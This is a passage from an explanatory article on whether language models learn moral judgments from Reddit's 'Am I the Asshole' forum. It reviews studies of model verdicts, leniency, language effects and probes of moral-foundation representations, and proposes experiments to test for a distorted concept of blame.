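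Psychologists already had another scheme, moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Yudkin and colleagues compared the two schemes using a dictionary of words associated with the foundations. Dilemmas about sharing resources correlated at 0.29 with the fairness foundation. Lying, betraying secrets and having inappropriate private feelings correlated below 0.1 with every foundation. Word counts are a crude measure, but the theory lacks a foundation for honesty, which the forum's users care about a great deal.

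The new catalog also depends on its makers' decisions. They grouped the 29 types into six themes using judgment rather than statistics, and they are open about how many types could fit under other themes. Stealing appears under "Social Norms" in their table but under fairness in their text.

### Do models give the forum's verdicts?

If models had copied the forum's moral categories, they should reach the same verdicts as the forum. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models the text of the 10,826 posts and definitions of the five labels. They chose posts that, as far as they knew, were too recent to be in the models' training data. The table also shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is what chance would produce, and negative when disagreement is systematic.

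| Judge | NTA | YTA | Agreement with the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | 17.0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 |

GPT-4 used NTA about as frequently as the forum did, but often for different posts. Two judges who used NTA at these rates would agree on about 60% of the posts by chance, and an alpha of 0.34 corresponds to agreement on roughly 73%.

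The models also disagreed with each other. In one post, a woman with social anxiety was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for emergency contraception, so she asked her sister to buy it, and the sister refused. The forum blamed the sister, Claude Haiku cleared her, GPT-4 blamed nobody and Gemma blamed both women. The highest agreement between any two models was 0.33. Most models were much more consistent with their own verdicts when asked again (0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku), so random variation doesn't explain their differences. Mistral chose NAH ("no assholes here") for 39.4% of the posts, but the forum almost never uses that label, so Mistral is unlikely to be copying the forum.

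Still, when more of the seven models chose NTA for a post, a larger share of commenters tended to have chosen it too. The models seem to respond to some of the same features of the stories as people do, but they could have learned to do so from novels, advice columns or any other writing about blame.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the three worst performers were small. Li and colleagues tested five stronger models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 847 popular posts from 2018 to 2025, many of which could have been in the training data. By majority vote, the models cleared 36% of the posters the forum had condemned and condemned 9.9% of those the forum had cleared.

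### Are models more lenient than people?

The choice of posts may account for some of this asymmetry, which looks like leniency. The verdict was YTA in 54% of the 847 posts, compared with 17% of the larger sample. Suppose the details of a story are twice as likely in a YTA post as in an NTA post. Among the 847 posts, the odds of YTA are then 2 × 454/393 = 2.3, so YTA is the better guess. At the forum's usual rates, the odds are 2 × 17/76.4 = 0.45, which makes NTA the better guess. A model that had learned the forum's usual rates would therefore look lenient on the 847 posts.

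On the more typical sample, four of the seven older models blamed posters more often than the forum did, if ESH counts as blaming the poster.

A larger follow-up by the same team, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), tested 13 models. Twelve condemned fewer posters than the forum did on the 847 posts, and all 13 were more lenient than the human answers on 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese test. The second result suggests that the leniency isn't specific to Reddit stories, although the researchers had rewritten the Chinese dilemmas as first-person "Am I the asshole?" posts, so what the models had learned about the forum could have affected those answers too.

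### The same story in two languages

Models can also change their verdicts when a story is translated. In the 2025 study, translating the posts into Chinese led DeepSeek and Qwen to condemn over 20% fewer of the posters whom the forum had condemned, but hardly changed Claude's verdicts.

The follow-up varied the language of the story and the language of the model's reasoning separately. Nine models judged every story in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Changing the language of reasoning moved the share of YTA verdicts on the forum's posts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. In one story, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test, and a model condemned them in English but sided with them in Chinese.

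Different values may not be the cause. Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts. To see what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's verdict from how prominent each moral concern is in a story:

log-odds of YTA = baseline + sum of (weight × prominence of each concern)

The weights kept nearly the same order in every combination of languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but the baseline changed. Suppose harm has a weight of 0.8 and a prominence of 1 in some story, and no other factor contributes. With a baseline of −0.4, the log-odds are 0.4 and the chance of YTA is 60%. With a baseline of −1.2, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the more likely verdict changes even though the weight on harm stays the same.

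### Could post-training hide a copied concept?

The strongest evidence against copying is that the models disagree with each other. They learned from much of the same web text, so if each had stored the forum's verdicts, or a rule that reproduces them, they should have agreed with each other at least as well as the forum's readers do. The effect of language shows that a model doesn't have one fixed verdict for each story, but this is weaker evidence because a concept learned from an English-language forum might well be most active in English.

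All this evidence comes from models already trained as assistants. That training could lower the baseline in the formula above by making a model more supportive of whoever is asking. A pretrained model might rank posters from least to most blameworthy as the forum does, and the assistant might keep that ranking but condemn only the worst. Measures of agreement on verdicts would then make a copied concept look independent. Researchers could check for this by having a pretrained model and the assistant built from it rank the same posts, then comparing both rankings with the share of commenters who blamed each poster.

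Russo and colleagues come closest to such a comparison because they use the split among commenters instead of the official verdict. They had a language model rewrite posts to remove signs of the forum, and kept the 1,618 that it no longer recognized. Then they asked ten models to judge each post as many times as people had. When nearly all commenters agreed, the models' split was close to theirs. When commenters divided almost evenly, the GPT models' split was off by about 34 percentage points.

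A model that had learned only official verdicts would show this pattern of larger gaps when commenters are more divided. If 95% of commenters say NTA ("not the asshole") and the model always does, the gap is 5 percentage points, and if 55% do, the gap is 45. But any model that gives the same verdict on a case every time would show the same pattern, whatever the source of its moral judgments.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten values they mentioned most, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. When the researchers prompted models with values sampled from what people mention on each topic, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8. Profiles based on moral foundations theory didn't help. The test favored the sampled values because they came from comments on the same stories, but they also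 reduced the gap from 24 points to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. The models could come much closer to the forum's range of opinion than they do by default, which suggests that they have learned more than their usual verdicts show.

### Moral concepts inside models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five original moral foundations in seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. Those for loyalty, for example, included a betrayal of one's group. They computed a direction for each foundation from differences between average activations. They then took Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation and projected them onto these directions.

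In all seven pretrained models, every direction separated the labeled posts from the comparison texts better than chance, so the distinctions don't come from post-training. Some separations were weak. The researchers report only that each direction ranked a random pair of texts correctly more than 55% of the time at the layer where it worked best.

Steering worked more clearly. In 68 of 70 cases, adding a foundation's direction steadily raised the model's agreement with that foundation on a standard questionnaire. Post-training more than tripled this effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but cut it to between about a half and a quarter in the Qwen models. A finished model's answers are therefore an unreliable guide to the moral concepts it had before post-training, as the argument about hidden copying requires.

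Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found that care divides into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress, among others. But they selected the features that best matched the theory's directions, so this search couldn't have found a moral concept that the theory lacks.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models organize the foundations as the theory does. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding groups together. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on small Olmo models without post-training, using 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences written by Claude. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense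 and topic. The foundations' representations therefore seem to share something, though it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

The theory's two groups didn't appear. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, were the most consistent pair. The test was weak because there are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so the theory's division would rank first by chance one time in ten. But it never ranked higher than fourth.

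Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Only about 12% of the probe direction for a typical dilemma lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for the planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the rest as a representation of the conflict itself. But each dilemma type had only about 16 training pairs, so much of the rest could instead reflect topic, wording or noise.

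Both studies took their categories from psychologists, not from a platform. They show that models can distinguish these categories, which supports the view that models learn moral structure from ordinary language. But neither study tested whether models have inherited the forum's labels or the 29 types of dilemma.

### Beliefs learned from reactions

A forum's moral outlook could reach a model even if developers removed every verdict, because the comments would still contain people's reactions. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues showed in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* that a model can learn a belief from reactions alone, even when they rarely state it. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about oneself, such as being incapable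 or being lovable, but almost never named it.

They then tested the models on questions about other topics, including rules for living, ways of coping and explanations of events. Each question had six possible answers, one for each belief in the study. Training raised the share of answers that matched the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

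The beliefs also changed the models' behavior on unrelated tasks, such as answering factual questions. Models trained to react as if they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, although both could answer the questions correctly.

By analogy, a model trained on thousands of comments that side with people who refuse their relatives' requests might learn that nobody owes their family much, even if no comment says so. But Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, not moral beliefs, and each set of reactions came from a single point of view. The effect weakened when they mixed in reactions from another belief, and forum commenters constantly contradict each other. The effect was also strongest when the reactions were the model's own replies, while forum comments in pretraining are more like another person's thoughts.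 In one Llama model, the shift was 22.0 points for its own replies and 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam.

The study also illustrates how a categorization scheme can separate beliefs more sharply than people do. Among 515 adults who took a shorter version of the test, those who gave an "incapable" answer to one kind of question were hardly more likely to give another "incapable" answer than a "worthless" or "unlovable" one. The models learned the negative beliefs as more distinct than they were in these people because the researchers had written a separate training set for each belief.

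### Distortion or disagreement?

A model whose verdict differs from that of the forum or a survey may disagree about the case without having a distorted concept of blame. To show that the forum has distorted the model's concept, researchers would need to find an error that the forum's categorization scheme would produce but ordinary leniency would not.

The definition of NTA suggests one. It clears the poster and blames the other party in a single step, so a model that had absorbed it might treat blame as something that has to land on somebody. Researchers could ask people and models to rate each side's blame from 0 to 100 in the story about the soup. They would then add an excuse that the friends knew nothing about, such as that the person who had soup lost a job that morning. The results might look like this, with the soup eater's blame first and the friends' second:

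| Judge | Without the excuse | With the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 40 and 30 | 20 and 30 |
| A more lenient model | 30 and 20 | 10 and 20 |
| A model with a distorted concept | 40 and 30 | 20 and 50 |

The lenient model assigns everyone a different amount of blame than people do, but the excuse changes its verdicts the same way it changes theirs. The distorted model's verdicts match people's exactly at first, but it then assigns the friends more blame for something they neither did nor knew about. Comparing verdicts only on the original story would flag the lenient model and miss the distorted one.

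To test whether the error comes from the forum, researchers would train small models on three versions of the same text: one with the forum's posts and comments intact, one with only the verdict labels removed, and one without the forum. If only the models trained with the labels made the error, the labels would be the cause. If the models trained without the labels also made it, but those trained without the forum did not, the cause would be the commenters' reasoning. If all the models made it, they probably learned it from people's general habit of looking for someone to blame. The test stories should be in the third person and ask for ratings rather than the forum's labels, because a model asked for a forum verdict should follow the forum's rules.
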